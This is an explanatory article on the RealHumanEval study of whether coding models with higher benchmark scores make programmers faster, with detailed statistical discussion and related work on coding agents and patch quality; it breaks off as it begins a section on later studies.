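# RealHumanEval: do higher code benchmark scores make programmers more productive?

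## What did the RealHumanEval study test, and how?

RealHumanEval is a user study, run on a web platform of the same name, that tested whether language models with higher scores on coding benchmarks make programmers faster. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) timed people solving short Python tasks, some working alone and others with a model. Models with higher scores tended to help more, but the gains in speed were not proportional to the gains in score.

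### What a benchmark score measures

A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of test problems that a model solves with no person involved. The study is named after HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced it along with Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. The researchers wrote the problems by hand because Codex had trained on much of the public code on GitHub, which already included solutions to many published exercises. For each problem, the model receives the first line of a function and a description of what the function should do. Automated tests, an average of 7.7 per problem, then check whether the model's code is correct.

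In one problem, the model must write a function that takes a list of whole numbers and returns the sum of the odd numbers in even positions. Python counts positions from zero, so in the list 5, 8, 7, 1 the even positions hold 5 and 7, and the answer is 12. In the list 30, 13, 24, 321 they hold 30 and 24, neither of which is odd, so the answer is 0. The function can be written in one line of code, but Codex got it right in about 17% of its attempts.

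Developers usually report HumanEval results as pass@1, the share of problems for which a model's first attempt passes all the tests. A model's output varies from one attempt to the next, so Chen and colleagues estimated the figure from 200 attempts per problem. More generally, pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts passes. If c out of n attempts at a problem pass, the problem contributes

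1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. This is one minus the chance that k attempts, drawn at random from the n, all fail. For k = 1 it reduces to c/n, and pass@1 is the average of that fraction over the 164 problems. Codex scored 28.8%.

HumanEval belongs to an earlier generation of models, and developers now report harder tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports results on two of them, Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE. Another is FrontierCode, which measures whether a patch is good enough to merge into a real open-source repository, according to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

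A score like this might not predict how much a model helps someone. HumanEval gives the model a full description of each problem and tests its whole answer, whereas a programmer has to decide what to ask, wait for the reply, read it and work out whether to trust it. A better model may then save little time if the extra problems it solves are ones the programmer would have finished quickly anyway, or if checking the code takes as long as writing it. The score can also understate a model's usefulness, because a nearly correct answer fails the tests but may still save someone ten minutes. Codex solved 70.2% of the problems when it had 100 attempts at each and the tests selected a correct one, so it could produce much more usable code than its pass@1 suggests, at least for a user able to tell good output from bad.

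Members of the same team had made the general point a year earlier in *Simulating Iterative Human-AI Interaction in Programming with LLMs* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2023). They argued that testing a model in isolation does not reveal its effect on people, and that user studies would, but their cost makes them hard to repeat for every new model. The concern also applies to work on real projects. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, gave AI agents 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Its *Research Update* (2025) found that the agents often wrote code that worked correctly but could not easily be used as it stood, because of shortcomings in its tests, formatting or general quality.

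Earlier user studies could not show whether models with higher benchmark scores help programmers more. Mozannar and colleagues point out that each study looked at a single model, often the one behind the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, and a single way of using it. Testing whether scores matter requires varying the model while keeping the rest of the setting fixed.

### The platform

The RealHumanEval website is similar to the sites people use to practise for programming interviews. One panel describes the task, and an editor contains some starter code. Participants can run their code at any time. When they submit it, the site checks it against hidden tests, and they can resubmit until it passes.

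Programmers who had help from a model got either autocomplete or chat, but not both. With autocomplete, a suggestion appeared in grey inside the editor whenever the programmer stopped typing for more than two seconds or pressed a key combination. Programmers pressed tab to accept the suggestion, and pressed escape or kept typing to reject it. With chat, they wrote questions in a side window and could copy code from the replies.

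Neither the autocomplete models nor the chat models received the task description. The autocomplete models received only the code before and after the cursor, and the chat models received only the conversation, not the contents of the editor. Unless the participant typed the task in, the model had to infer it. The team wanted to imitate ordinary work, where the aim of a piece of code is mostly known only to the programmer. The study and the benchmark therefore test somewhat different abilities, even on the same problem, and two models with very different HumanEval scores could perform much more similarly when both have to infer the task.

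The RealHumanEval team ran every model at a temperature of 1. Temperature controls how random a model's output is, and Chen and colleagues got the best pass@1 from one of their models at 0.2. The team ranked its models by benchmark scores from earlier publications, so those scores don't measure how often the models would have passed under the study's own settings. The autocomplete suggestions varied randomly in length from 10 to 120 tokens (word fragments), with an average of 64, and could break off in the middle of a statement. Commercial assistants have features that the platform lacks, and the team concedes that the study may underestimate how much such products help their users.

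The platform logged each suggestion with the code around it and whether the participant accepted it, each chat message with its reply and how many times the participant copied from the reply, and the full contents of the editor every 15 seconds. Mozannar and colleagues released these data, the interface and the analysis code on the project page for *The RealHumanEval*. The study used the logs to measure productivity in two ways, by task time (the seconds a participant took to complete a task) and by the number of tasks completed. It also used them to measure preferences, for example by the share of suggestions that participants accepted. In a questionnaire at the end, participants rated the model's helpfulness from 1 to 10 and described how demanding the session had been.

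### The tasks

Each session began with a tutorial exercise, computing the sum and product of a list. Participants then had 35 minutes to solve as many tasks as possible, one at a time. A skip button appeared after ten minutes on a task. The rules forbade outside help, including Google, Stack Overflow and ChatGPT, and the editor blocked text pasted from outside the platform. Sessions took place online with no experimenter present, so apart from the block on pasting, the study relied on participants to follow this rule honestly.

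The team prepared 17 tasks, including the tutorial. Nine are algorithmic, and eight of those come from HumanEval. Four involve editing or extending existing code. In one of these, participants complete a program that stores users' passwords and checks their logins. The other four are data tasks, three of which require turning one table into another. In pilots, the team checked that an experienced programmer could finish each task in under 20 minutes and that no model could solve all of them, since participants could otherwise have just accepted the model's output.

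One of the data tasks shows how the team kept the models from doing all the work. Participants got an input table and the output that their code had to produce from it, here side by side:

| In 1 | In 2 | In 3 | In 4 | In 5 | Out 1 | Out 2 | Out 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 1 | 5.38817 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8.38817 |
| 9 | 2 | 4.19195 | 5 | 8 | 15 | 3 | 9.19195 |
| 10 | 8 | 6.8522 | 8 | 1 | 25 | 9 | 14.8522 |
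| 6 | 7 | 2.04452 | 8 | 7 | 31 | 8 | 10.0445 |
| 1 | 10 | 8.78117 | 10 | 10 | 32 | 11 | 18.7812 |
| | | | | | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | | | | | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The instructions did not explain the rule, so participants had to work out that the first output column is a running total of the first input column (6, then 6 + 9 = 15), the second adds 1 to each entry, and the third is the sum of input columns three and four. The fifth input column is not used, and two rows of zeros go at the bottom. Someone who has worked out the rule needs only a short piece of code, which a model can write from a one-sentence request.

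The team arranged the tasks in five sets and gave each participant one set at random. After the tutorial, each set has seven tasks, and the first is the same in all five. The kinds of task are unevenly distributed, with no data task in one set and no editing task in another. Participants completed 3.6 tasks on average, so many never reached the later tasks in their set, and comparisons between kinds of task rest on fewer people than took part in the study. To allow for differences in difficulty between the sets, the team repeated its main analysis, measuring each result by how many standard deviations it was from its set's average, and found the same trends.

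### The participants and their groups

The team recruited 263 adults living in the United States through university mailing lists and social media. All had answered a simple Python question correctly, and each received a $15 gift card regardless of their results. The analysis includes 243 of them. Four in five were computer science students, 11% worked in software development and 7% worked in AI. Only 35% had less than two years of professional programming experience. Two thirds used AI for coding at least once a week, and 11% had never used it for coding.

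The study excluded 20 of its 263 participants because they had either completed no task or gone 15 minutes without writing code. A rule like this can distort a comparison slightly, since it depends on what happened after participants joined their groups. A helpful model might help a weak programmer finish one task and stay in the data, while a similar programmer working alone would be excluded, making the unaided group look faster than it was. With so few exclusions, the effect is probably small.

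Each participant worked under one condition only. The control group, 39 people, had the editor and no model. The other groups had about 25 to 35 people each:

| Model | Autocomplete group | Chat group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CodeLlama-7b | yes | yes |
| CodeLlama-34b | yes | yes |
| GPT-3.5 | yes | yes |
| GPT-4o | no | yes |

CodeLlama is a family of coding models from Meta, and 7b and 34b are model sizes in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The GPT models are OpenAI's. In each of the first three rows, the two groups used related models with similar benchmark scores. The autocomplete group used a base model, which continues a text, and the chat group used a version trained for conversation. The team picked these three pairs because their HumanEval scores rise clearly from the first to the third.

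The seven models and the control group make eight conditions. The current text of the paper, from October 2024, still gives seven, the correct number for the first version, which had 213 participants and six models in April 2024. After OpenAI released GPT-4o in May, the team added a group of 30 participants to test it, bringing the total to 243.

The team pre-registered the design, meaning they filed a dated description of it before collecting any data so that readers could compare the plan with what was done. The plan did not include GPT-4o and called for 50 people per group. Recruitment fell short and the groups ended up with about 30 each, which leaves wide margins of error around any comparison between two of them. In response, the team pooled the autocomplete and chat groups for each model in its main comparison with the control group. This nearly doubles the number of people behind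 each estimate but treats two rather different kinds of help as one. The 888 completed tasks do not make up for the shortfall, because the analysis averages over each person's tasks and counts every participant once.

The pre-registration did not cover the analysis plan. The team applied a standard correction (Benjamini–Hochberg) that limits false positives when testing many differences at once, but such corrections cannot account for choices analysts make after the data are collected. The team describes everything beyond the main comparisons as exploratory.

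The GPT-4o results need the most caution. The researchers randomly assigned participants to the other seven groups and kept programming experience roughly even across them. The GPT-4o participants joined later and all used that model, with no new control group. If they happened to be faster or slower programmers than the earlier participants, the difference would look like an effect of the model.

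## Did the models make programmers faster, and did chat and autocomplete differ?

Participants without a model took an average of 400 seconds per task. Those with GPT-3.5, CodeLlama-34b or GPT-4o were at least a minute faster on average, and those with CodeLlama-7b were slightly slower. Only the GPT-3.5 difference is statistically significant by the usual standard. The table combines the autocomplete and chat groups for each model except GPT-4o, which had only a chat group.

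| Model | Change in task time (seconds) | As a share of 400 seconds | p-value | Approximate 95% confidence interval (seconds) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | −78 | −20% | 0.04 | −152 to −4 |
| CodeLlama-34b | −64 | −16% | 0.12 | −145 to +17 |
| GPT-4o | −60 | −15% | 0.10 | −131 to +11 |
| CodeLlama-7b | +10 | +3% | – | – |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the model had no effect. It is about 4% for GPT-3.5, just under the customary limit of 5%. It is 12% for CodeLlama-34b and 10% for GPT-4o, so chance could plausibly explain the differences for those two models.

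These two models may still have saved time. A 95% confidence interval is the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data, and for CodeLlama-34b it runs from 17 seconds lost to well over two minutes saved. The intervals in the table are rough because they were calculated from the p-values using a normal approximation, and they would be narrower if the team had already adjusted the p-values for multiple testing. Even for GPT-3.5, the true saving could be anywhere from a few seconds, which nobody would notice, to two and a half minutes. The results also don't show that GPT-3.5 helped and the other two didn't, since the savings of 78, 64 and 60 seconds differ very little compared with the width of any of the intervals.

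On average, only one model made programmers slower than they were when working alone, and the difference was 10 seconds. On their project page, Mozannar and colleagues write that weaker models tended to slow users down and reduce the number of tasks they completed. This fairly describes how the models' averages compare with each other, but it is too strong as a comparison with working alone.

### Tasks completed

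No group completed significantly more tasks than the control group, though participants with a model did attempt more. Mozannar and colleagues suspect that 35 minutes was too short to show a difference, given how long each task takes.

The arithmetic gives this explanation some support. Saving 78 seconds on each of the 3.6 tasks the average participant completed would free up about 4 minutes and 40 seconds, while one more task at the GPT-3.5 group's pace takes about 5 minutes and 20 seconds. A typical participant would therefore run out of time partway through an extra task, which would count as attempted but not completed.

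Some participants would still have had time to finish an extra task, so the speed gain could have raised the average by up to 0.9 tasks per person. The study may have been too small to detect that. If the number of tasks completed had a standard deviation of two, a study with 39 people in the control group and about 60 using GPT-3.5 would find a significant effect only a little more than half the time when the true gain was 0.9 tasks.

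Longer sessions might not have changed the result. Task time covers only completed tasks. At 400 seconds each, 3.6 tasks take 24 minutes, and the remaining 11 minutes presumably went on tasks that participants skipped or never finished. The models may have sped up tasks that people could have solved anyway, but not helped them solve harder ones. In that case, longer sessions would have increased the number of completed tasks only for people who still had tasks left that they could solve.

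### Kinds of task

The effect on time differed greatly between kinds of task. With a model, participants spent 26% to 28% less time on data tasks and 13% to 17% less on editing existing code, but 11% to 12% more on algorithmic problems. The ranges reflect differences between versions of the paper. The team calls this evidence suggestive, and it comes from an exploratory analysis that pools all the models.

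Nearly all the algorithmic problems come from HumanEval, so the models seem to have helped least on the kind of problem that the benchmark measures. One reason may be that the team made sure to include problems that GPT-3.5 gets wrong, because it does well on HumanEval. A plausible but wrong answer takes time to read and repair. Most participants were also computer science students, who had probably practised many short exercises like these and could write the code themselves.

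Unlike the other tasks, data tasks require commands from pandas, a Python library for handling tables. A model can supply these commands to someone who doesn't remember them. Participants with chat also sent more messages on data tasks than on any other kind.

### Chat and autocomplete

The data don't show that either chat or autocomplete made people faster than the other. For a given model, participants with chat and participants with autocomplete performed about equally well, and the general pattern across models appeared in both groups. However, with only about 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference of a minute per task.

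The clear difference was in how people felt about the help. Participants rated chat as significantly more helpful than autocomplete (p < 0.001). These are separate judgements by separate people, not a direct comparison. Frustration, which participants rated from 1 to 20, depended on the model as well:

| Model | Autocomplete | Chat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CodeLlama-7b | 11.9 | 9.5 |
| CodeLlama-34b | 13.5 | 11.0 |
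| GPT-3.5 | 8.1 | 10.1 |

The control group averaged 9.6. People who used autocomplete with either CodeLlama model were more frustrated than people working alone, while those who used it with GPT-3.5 were the least frustrated of all. Autocomplete interrupts people whether or not they want help, so its bad suggestions may be harder to ignore than those in a chat window.

Participants' main complaint about both chat and autocomplete was that the model didn't understand what they were trying to do. This was partly because the platform withheld the task description from every model. Autocomplete users complained that suggestions were irrelevant to their existing code. One rejected suggestion repeated imports already in the program, and another ended in Korean. Chat users had to explain the problem themselves and then fit the reply into their own code. They wanted the assistant to see the editor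 and the latest error message, and to ask questions when a request was unclear. Some replies were also too long.

Participants accepted autocomplete suggestions 3 to 10 times as often when they requested them as when the suggestions appeared automatically. Someone who requests a suggestion may have prepared for it by writing a comment that describes the next step. Autocomplete users added about twice as many comments to their code as the control group, although the models wrote some of those comments. Someone who has stopped typing may be thinking, and an unwanted suggestion can break their concentration.

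Unrequested help can still be useful if it is better timed. *Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) extended the RealHumanEval interface with a chat assistant that makes suggestions without being asked. The assistant uses GPT-4o and can read the participant's code and error messages. It waits until the person has been idle for five seconds, leaves at least 20 seconds between suggestions, and steps in immediately when code fails to run. In a study of 65 students, it raised the number of test cases participants passed by 12% to 18% compared with ordinary chat. Unlike a count of completed tasks, this measure includes partial progress. The form of support can therefore affect how much people get done, even though chat and autocomplete showed no clear difference in RealHumanEval.

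### Do people work faster with the models they prefer?

A company that sells a coding assistant can easily count how often users accept its suggestions. Measuring how long their work would have taken with a different model is much harder. If acceptance tracked speed, companies could use it as a cheap substitute. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that it doesn't, mainly because of CodeLlama-34b:

| Model | Suggestions accepted | Chat replies copied | Change in task time (seconds) |
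| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeLlama-7b | 9% | 29% | +10 |
| CodeLlama-34b | 5% | 27% | −64 |
| GPT-3.5 | 15% | 35% | −78 |

Participants accepted fewer suggestions from CodeLlama-34b than from the weaker CodeLlama-7b, but those using the larger model were faster. Preference measures, such as how often participants accepted suggestions, agreed with participants' own ratings of how helpful the model was.

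RealHumanEval is good evidence that acceptance rates can mislead, but it can't establish that acceptance and speed are generally unrelated. The difference in acceptance between the two CodeLlama models could well be chance (p = 0.19), and the differences in copying aren't significant either. The only clear difference in acceptance is between CodeLlama-34b and GPT-3.5 (p < 0.001), and the model whose suggestions were accepted more often also had the lower average task time. With only three models, one pair in the wrong order is enough to make the rankings by preference and speed disagree.

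Participants may also have had specific reasons to dislike CodeLlama-34b more than its effect on their speed would justify. In the questionnaire, 54% of the responses about its autocomplete version mentioned a lack of context, compared with 32% for CodeLlama-7b and 28% for GPT-3.5. Participants could reject most of its suggestions by continuing to type, so a low acceptance rate need not have slowed them down much. When they requested a suggestion, they seemed to prefer CodeLlama-34b to CodeLlama-7b, so unwanted suggestions may have been part of the problem.

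The chat version took about 10 seconds to reply, twice as long as the other two models, and one participant sometimes found it quicker to work from memory. But participants sent only 2.7 messages per task on average, so an extra five seconds per reply adds about 14 seconds to a task. That is enough to annoy people but not to cancel out a saving of a minute, and the team found that the delay had no significant effect on performance.

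The acceptance rate also doesn't measure what happens after people accept a suggestion. They accept it before running it and often before reading it properly. If the code is wrong, they have to find the mistake and delete or rewrite the code, but the suggestion still counts as a success. The study's data show how participants later edited accepted code, and Mozannar and colleagues propose using this data to train models whose suggestions are more likely to stay in the program. The share of accepted code that stays might indicate speed better than the acceptance rate, although correct code can stay even if the programmer could have typed it just as quickly.

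### From copilots to agents

Autocomplete and chat leave the programmer in charge of every step, whereas a coding agent can take a request, find and edit the relevant files, run the program and correct its own errors. *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) compared the two ways of working with 20 students who regularly used GitHub Copilot and had never used an agent. Each student worked on the same type of task for 40 minutes with Copilot and 40 minutes with OpenHands, an open-source agent, in random order.

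The tasks were much closer to real software work than those in RealHumanEval. Some participants fixed bugs in established open-source projects, some added features to the plotting library matplotlib, and others collected and analysed data from the web. For the bug-fixing and data tasks, the team chose problems OpenHands had failed to solve on its own.

Participants solved 25% of tasks correctly with Copilot (5 of 20 people) and 60% with OpenHands (12 of 20; p = 0.02). The success rate more than doubled, rising by 35 percentage points, which Chen and colleagues incorrectly describe as a 35% increase. Nobody who attempted either data task with Copilot solved it, while some participants solved them with OpenHands.

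Among correct solutions, participants spent 25.1 minutes with Copilot and 12.5 with the agent (p = 0.01), but the agent figure counts only the time they spent reading its output and writing instructions. With the agent's running time included, the total was 27.9 minutes, so the work took about as long as with Copilot but required less of the person's attention. That is useful to someone who has other things to do in the meantime, but participants in this study had only the one task, and one complained of just sitting there. The time comparison also rests on very few Copilot solutions, and because it leaves out everyone who failed, it compares different people doing different tasks.

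The study doesn't isolate the form of support as cleanly as RealHumanEval does. OpenHands always ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, while Copilot users could choose between several models, and Copilot already had an agent mode that asked users to approve each edit. Three of the four authors also list an affiliation with All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands. Here too, participants' preferences didn't match their performance. They found the agent less mentally taxing and said it let them do things they couldn't do before, but 55% understood Copilot's output better, and most would have preferred to keep using Copilot.

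Observational data from a far larger group also show bigger effects from agents. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved sets of code changes) by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work independently brought it to 180%. With all three, software releases rose by only 30%. The newer tools also ran on newer models, so these figures don't separate the effect of the type of tool from the effect of the model.

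*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 students either an agent or a chatbot restricted to short, generic snippets of code, with the same model behind both. Agent users built a small website faster and more accurately but understood their own code less well, and they still preferred the agent.

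## Did speed rise in proportion to benchmark scores?

Among participants who used chat, speed did not rise in proportion to benchmark scores. CodeLlama-34b scores 19% higher than CodeLlama-7b on HumanEval, and its users took 22.8% less time per task. GPT-3.5 scores 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but its users took only 8.3% less time, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4o brought no significant gain over GPT-3.5. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that after a certain point, higher scores may not make a model more useful in practice.

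| Chat model | HumanEval pass@1 | Score gain over the model above | Cut in task time from the model above | 95% confidence interval for the cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeLlama-7b | 34.8% | – | – | – |
| CodeLlama-34b | 41.5% | 19% | 22.8% | 2.8% to 38.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.8% | 85% | 8.3% | −11.2% to 24.6% |

The averages that combine chat and autocomplete show the same pattern. Programmers took 410 seconds per task with CodeLlama-7b, 336 with CodeLlama-34b and 322 with GPT-3.5. Task time was therefore 18% lower with CodeLlama-34b than with CodeLlama-7b, and a further 4% lower with GPT-3.5.

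These estimates suggest diminishing returns, but the study was too small to confirm this. The data also fit a constant gain in speed per benchmark point, though less well.

### Where the scores come from

*Code Llama* (Rozière, Gehring and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the models, reports both CodeLlama scores. They correspond to 57 and 68 correct answers out of 164, so the 19% gain is a difference of 11 problems. If the 164 problems are a random sample of similar ones and the two results are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 6.7-point lead is about −4 to +17 points. This interval is probably too wide, since models tend to solve the same easy problems, but the true lead could still be much smaller or larger than 19%. The 13-billion-parameter model in the same family scored 42.7%, slightly more than CodeLlama-34b.

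The GPT-3.5 score is less certain. The figure of 85% above CodeLlama-34b matches a GPT-3.5 score of 76.8% on the leaderboard of EvalPlus, a project that tests models' code more strictly than HumanEval does. That score is for a version from November 2023, but the study's participants used one from June. The EvalPlus paper, *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023), reports 73.2% for an earlier version, which is 76% above CodeLlama-34b's score.

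Rozière and colleagues, however, list GPT-3.5 at 48.1%, a figure they took from OpenAI. That is only 16% higher than CodeLlama-34b's score. If it were right, the two gains in score would be about equal and much of the puzzle would disappear. Their table even puts GPT-3.5 below CodeLlama-34b, at 52.2% against 57.0%, on MBPP, the other benchmark the RealHumanEval team used to rank its models. The score of 73.2% is probably a better guide, because Liu and colleagues ran the test themselves on a version of GPT-3.5 only about a month older than the one participants used.

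The gaps also depend on how thorough the tests are. Liu and colleagues raised the average number of tests per problem from 9.6 to 764, and GPT-3.5's score fell from 73.2% to 63.4%. Among the base versions of CodeLlama, which the autocomplete groups used, the 34b model's lead over the 7b model shrank from 37% to 25%.

### What "proportional" could mean

The paper doesn't define "proportional". The simplest meaning would be that each extra percentage point on HumanEval cuts task time by a fixed percentage. CodeLlama-34b leads CodeLlama-7b by 6.7 points, so a 22.8% cut comes to 3.4% per point. At that rate, GPT-3.5's lead of 35.3 points would cut task time by 120%, which is impossible.

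Measuring gains in score as percentages instead of points doesn't solve the problem. Between the two CodeLlama models, a 19% higher score came with a 22.8% cut in time. At that rate, GPT-3.5's 85% higher score should cut time by 102%, which is impossible. Given the difference between the CodeLlama models, no result for GPT-3.5 could have been proportional by either measure. A lower rate would avoid the contradiction here, but any fixed cut in time per relative gain becomes impossible once the gain in score is large enough.

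A more sensible standard is constant elasticity. Elasticity is the percentage change in task time that goes with a 1% change in benchmark score. If it stays the same at every level, then

new time / old time = (new score / old score)^e,

where e is the elasticity, which is negative if higher scores save time. At −0.3, for example, doubling the score cuts task time by 19%, and doubling it again cuts the remaining time by another 19%. Time keeps falling but never reaches zero.

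If the elasticity of task time with respect to benchmark score were −0.3, CodeLlama-34b's users would take about 5% less time than CodeLlama-7b's (1.19^−0.3 ≈ 0.95), and GPT-3.5's users would take about 17% less time than CodeLlama-34b's (1.85^−0.3 ≈ 0.83). Both predictions lie inside the published confidence intervals, as do those for any elasticity between about −0.16 and −0.46. The study's estimates imply very different elasticities, about −1.5 between the CodeLlama models and −0.14 between CodeLlama-34b and GPT-3.5, but they are too imprecise to rule out the same elasticity for both comparisons.

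### How much could be chance?

Checking each prediction against its own interval is a lenient test, because an elasticity of −0.3 is well below one estimate and well above the other. Testing whether both comparisons share one elasticity gives a p-value of about 0.08, which is some evidence of diminishing returns but doesn't meet the customary 0.05 threshold. With the lower GPT-3.5 score of 48.1%, the p-value rises to about 0.4. The paper doesn't include this test, so these p-values are rough calculations from its published intervals. They assume that the benchmark scores are exact, that task times vary about equally within each group, and that the logarithms of those times are roughly normally distributed.

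The two comparisons also share the CodeLlama-34b group. If its members happened to be fast programmers, their speed would increase the measured gain from CodeLlama-7b to CodeLlama-34b and reduce the gain from CodeLlama-34b to GPT-3.5. If the group was 10% faster than an average set of participants would have been, correcting for that would lower the first gain from 22.8% to about 14% and raise the second from 8.3% to about 17%. This would remove most of the apparent slowdown in returns. With 30 people per group and the spread of task times in this study, a group would be at least that fast by chance roughly one time in ten.

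Comparing CodeLlama-7b with GPT-3.5 avoids the shared group. GPT-3.5's benchmark score was 2.2 times as high, and the published figures imply that its users took about 29% less time than CodeLlama-7b's, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12% to 43%. The evidence that a much better model saves more time is therefore stronger than the evidence about where the gains level off.

The groups were too small to measure the levelling off well. Participants' task times had a standard deviation of 153 seconds, so a comparison of two groups of 30 people has an 80% chance of finding a significant difference only if the true gap is at least about 110 seconds, nearly a third of the average task time. An 8.3% improvement on CodeLlama-34b's average of 336 seconds is only 28 seconds. The study had about a one in ten chance of detecting a gap that small. Raising that chance to 80% would take roughly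 470 people per group.

Those estimates don't come from the paper either. They assume a two-sided test at the 5% level, approximately normal averages, and that 153 seconds is the spread between participants. The published interval for GPT-3.5 is somewhat narrower than the estimates imply. An estimate based on that interval's width is about 300 people per group, which is still ten times the number the study had.

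The lack of a significant speed gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o is little evidence either way on whether returns had begun to diminish. GPT-3.5 already scored 76.8%, so even a perfect model could improve on its score by only 30%. At an elasticity of −0.3, that would make users less than 8% faster, far too small a difference for this study to detect.

### Why might a much higher score save little time?

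If the pattern is real, one possible cause is that a model can speed up only part of a task. Suppose a task takes 400 seconds without help, and a model can help with only 160 of those seconds. The programmer spends the other 240 reading the instructions, deciding what to do and testing the result, so even a perfect model couldn't bring the total below 240 seconds.

That limit doesn't explain why the larger jump in score saved less time. If each model removed a share of the 160 seconds equal to its HumanEval score, the task would take 344 seconds with CodeLlama-7b, 334 with CodeLlama-34b and 277 with GPT-3.5. Time would fall by 3% from CodeLlama-7b to CodeLlama-34b and by 17% from CodeLlama-34b to GPT-3.5, but the study found the larger drop between the two CodeLlama models. Something else must have made CodeLlama-34b's lead over CodeLlama-7b save more time than their scores suggest, or GPT-3.5's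 lead over CodeLlama-34b save less.

A weak model's wrong answers can also waste users' time. But if each wrong answer wastes about the same amount, task time still falls steadily with each extra point of score, and GPT-3.5's 35-point lead over CodeLlama-7b should save more time than CodeLlama-34b's 7-point lead. For wrong answers to explain the results, CodeLlama-7b would have to be worse to work with than its score implies.

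Some participants' comments suggest that CodeLlama-34b was better than CodeLlama-7b at holding a conversation, which HumanEval doesn't test because each problem is a single request. Users of CodeLlama-7b's chat in particular asked for more consistency between messages, and one complained that it couldn't refer back to earlier ones. If the larger model was much better at this, its users could have saved far more time than a 19% higher score would suggest. However, CodeLlama-34b's slower replies would have reduced its advantage over CodeLlama-7b and increased GPT-3.5's advantage over CodeLlama-34b.

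GPT-3.5's lead may have counted for less because the team deliberately included HumanEval problems that GPT-3.5 gets wrong. It would solve a smaller share of these tasks than the 77% it solves on HumanEval. CodeLlama-34b probably fails many of the same problems, but its score was lower and had less room to fall. The 85% gap could therefore have been much smaller on the tasks participants faced. Running each model on the study's 17 tasks with no person involved would measure that gap and give a fairer figure to compare with task time.

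Missing context could have had a similar effect. Chat users had to describe the task themselves, and their messages averaged 105 characters. The description of the login task runs to several hundred, with separate requirements for adding users, removing them and changing passwords. Even a stronger model can't meet requirements that the user leaves out. The problems that GPT-3.5 solves and CodeLlama-34b doesn't are probably harder on average, and a short request may omit more of their important details. Complaints about missing context were not significantly less common with GPT-3.5 than with the CodeLlama models, which suggests that a better model did little to fix this problem.

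Checking the output takes time even when it is correct. In *Reading Between the Lines*, an earlier study of GitHub Copilot, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) recorded 21 programmers at a large organisation as they worked on tasks of up to 20 minutes. Immediately afterwards, the programmers watched the recordings and labelled what they had been doing at each moment. On average, they spent 22.4% of the session thinking about and checking suggestions, more than on any other activity, and 14% writing new code. In total, they spent 51.5% of the session on activities specific to using Copilot, which also included writing prompts, waiting for suggestions and editing them.

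Accepting code without checking it mostly postponed the work. Programmers later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted intending to check them afterwards, compared with 18% of those they had checked first. The figures are for Copilot as it was in August 2022, and 11 of the 21 participants had never used it before. The study had no group without Copilot, so we can't tell from it whether checking took more time than Copilot saved.

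If programmers check a strong model's code as carefully as a weak model's, checking limits the total time saved, like any other part of a task that a model can't shorten. Checking would cause diminishing returns only if the extra code that a better model gets right takes longer to check. That is plausible, since this code solves harder problems, but RealHumanEval's published results don't separate checking time from the rest of the task time.

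### When passing the tests isn't enough

Software projects usually need more than code that passes tests, so a higher benchmark score could save even less time there than in RealHumanEval. In its August 2025 study of 18 real tasks, METR found that an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38% of its attempts. METR staff reviewed 15 of the agent's proposed code changes and found none ready to use as is. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or similar problems.

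METR estimated that those four patches would take a person an average of 26 minutes each to fix, about a third of the 1.3 hours people had originally spent on the tasks. The average for all 15 patches was 42 minutes, which implies about 48 minutes for those that failed the tests. Passing the tests therefore saved about 22 minutes of repair work rather than the full 1.3 hours. These are rough estimates by people who hadn't written the original code, and both projects have unusually high standards. A less demanding project might accept more of the patches unchanged.

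METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a larger follow-up, examined whether usable code increases as fast as test scores. PRs, or pull requests, are patches submitted to a project's maintainers for review, and SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects. Four maintainers of such projects reviewed 296 patches by agents built on five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests. That estimate is adjusted for inconsistency in the reviews, because the maintainers approved only 68% of a set of human-written patches that their projects had accepted.

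The share of patches that maintainers would accept rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, but the difference isn't significant at the 5% level (standard error 5.5 points). When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The agents had just one attempt at each problem, whereas a human developer would normally revise the code after a review. Developers working with an agent can make such revisions themselves, but *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) found no significant increase in the amount of code developers merged after switching to a higher-scoring model.

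## Have later studies found the same, and what follows for forecasts?

Later studies that compare models have also found either modest gains from better models or no detectable gain. None repeats RealHumanEval, though. The largest experiment covers office work, and the main programming study counts finished code changes but doesn't measure how long they took.

### Thirteen models in office work

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers professional tasks such as evaluating vendor contracts or analysing an A/B test. The tasks took 26 minutes on average. Participants worked alone or with one of 13 models in a chat window, and earned $15 for a satisfactory submission or $30 for a good one.

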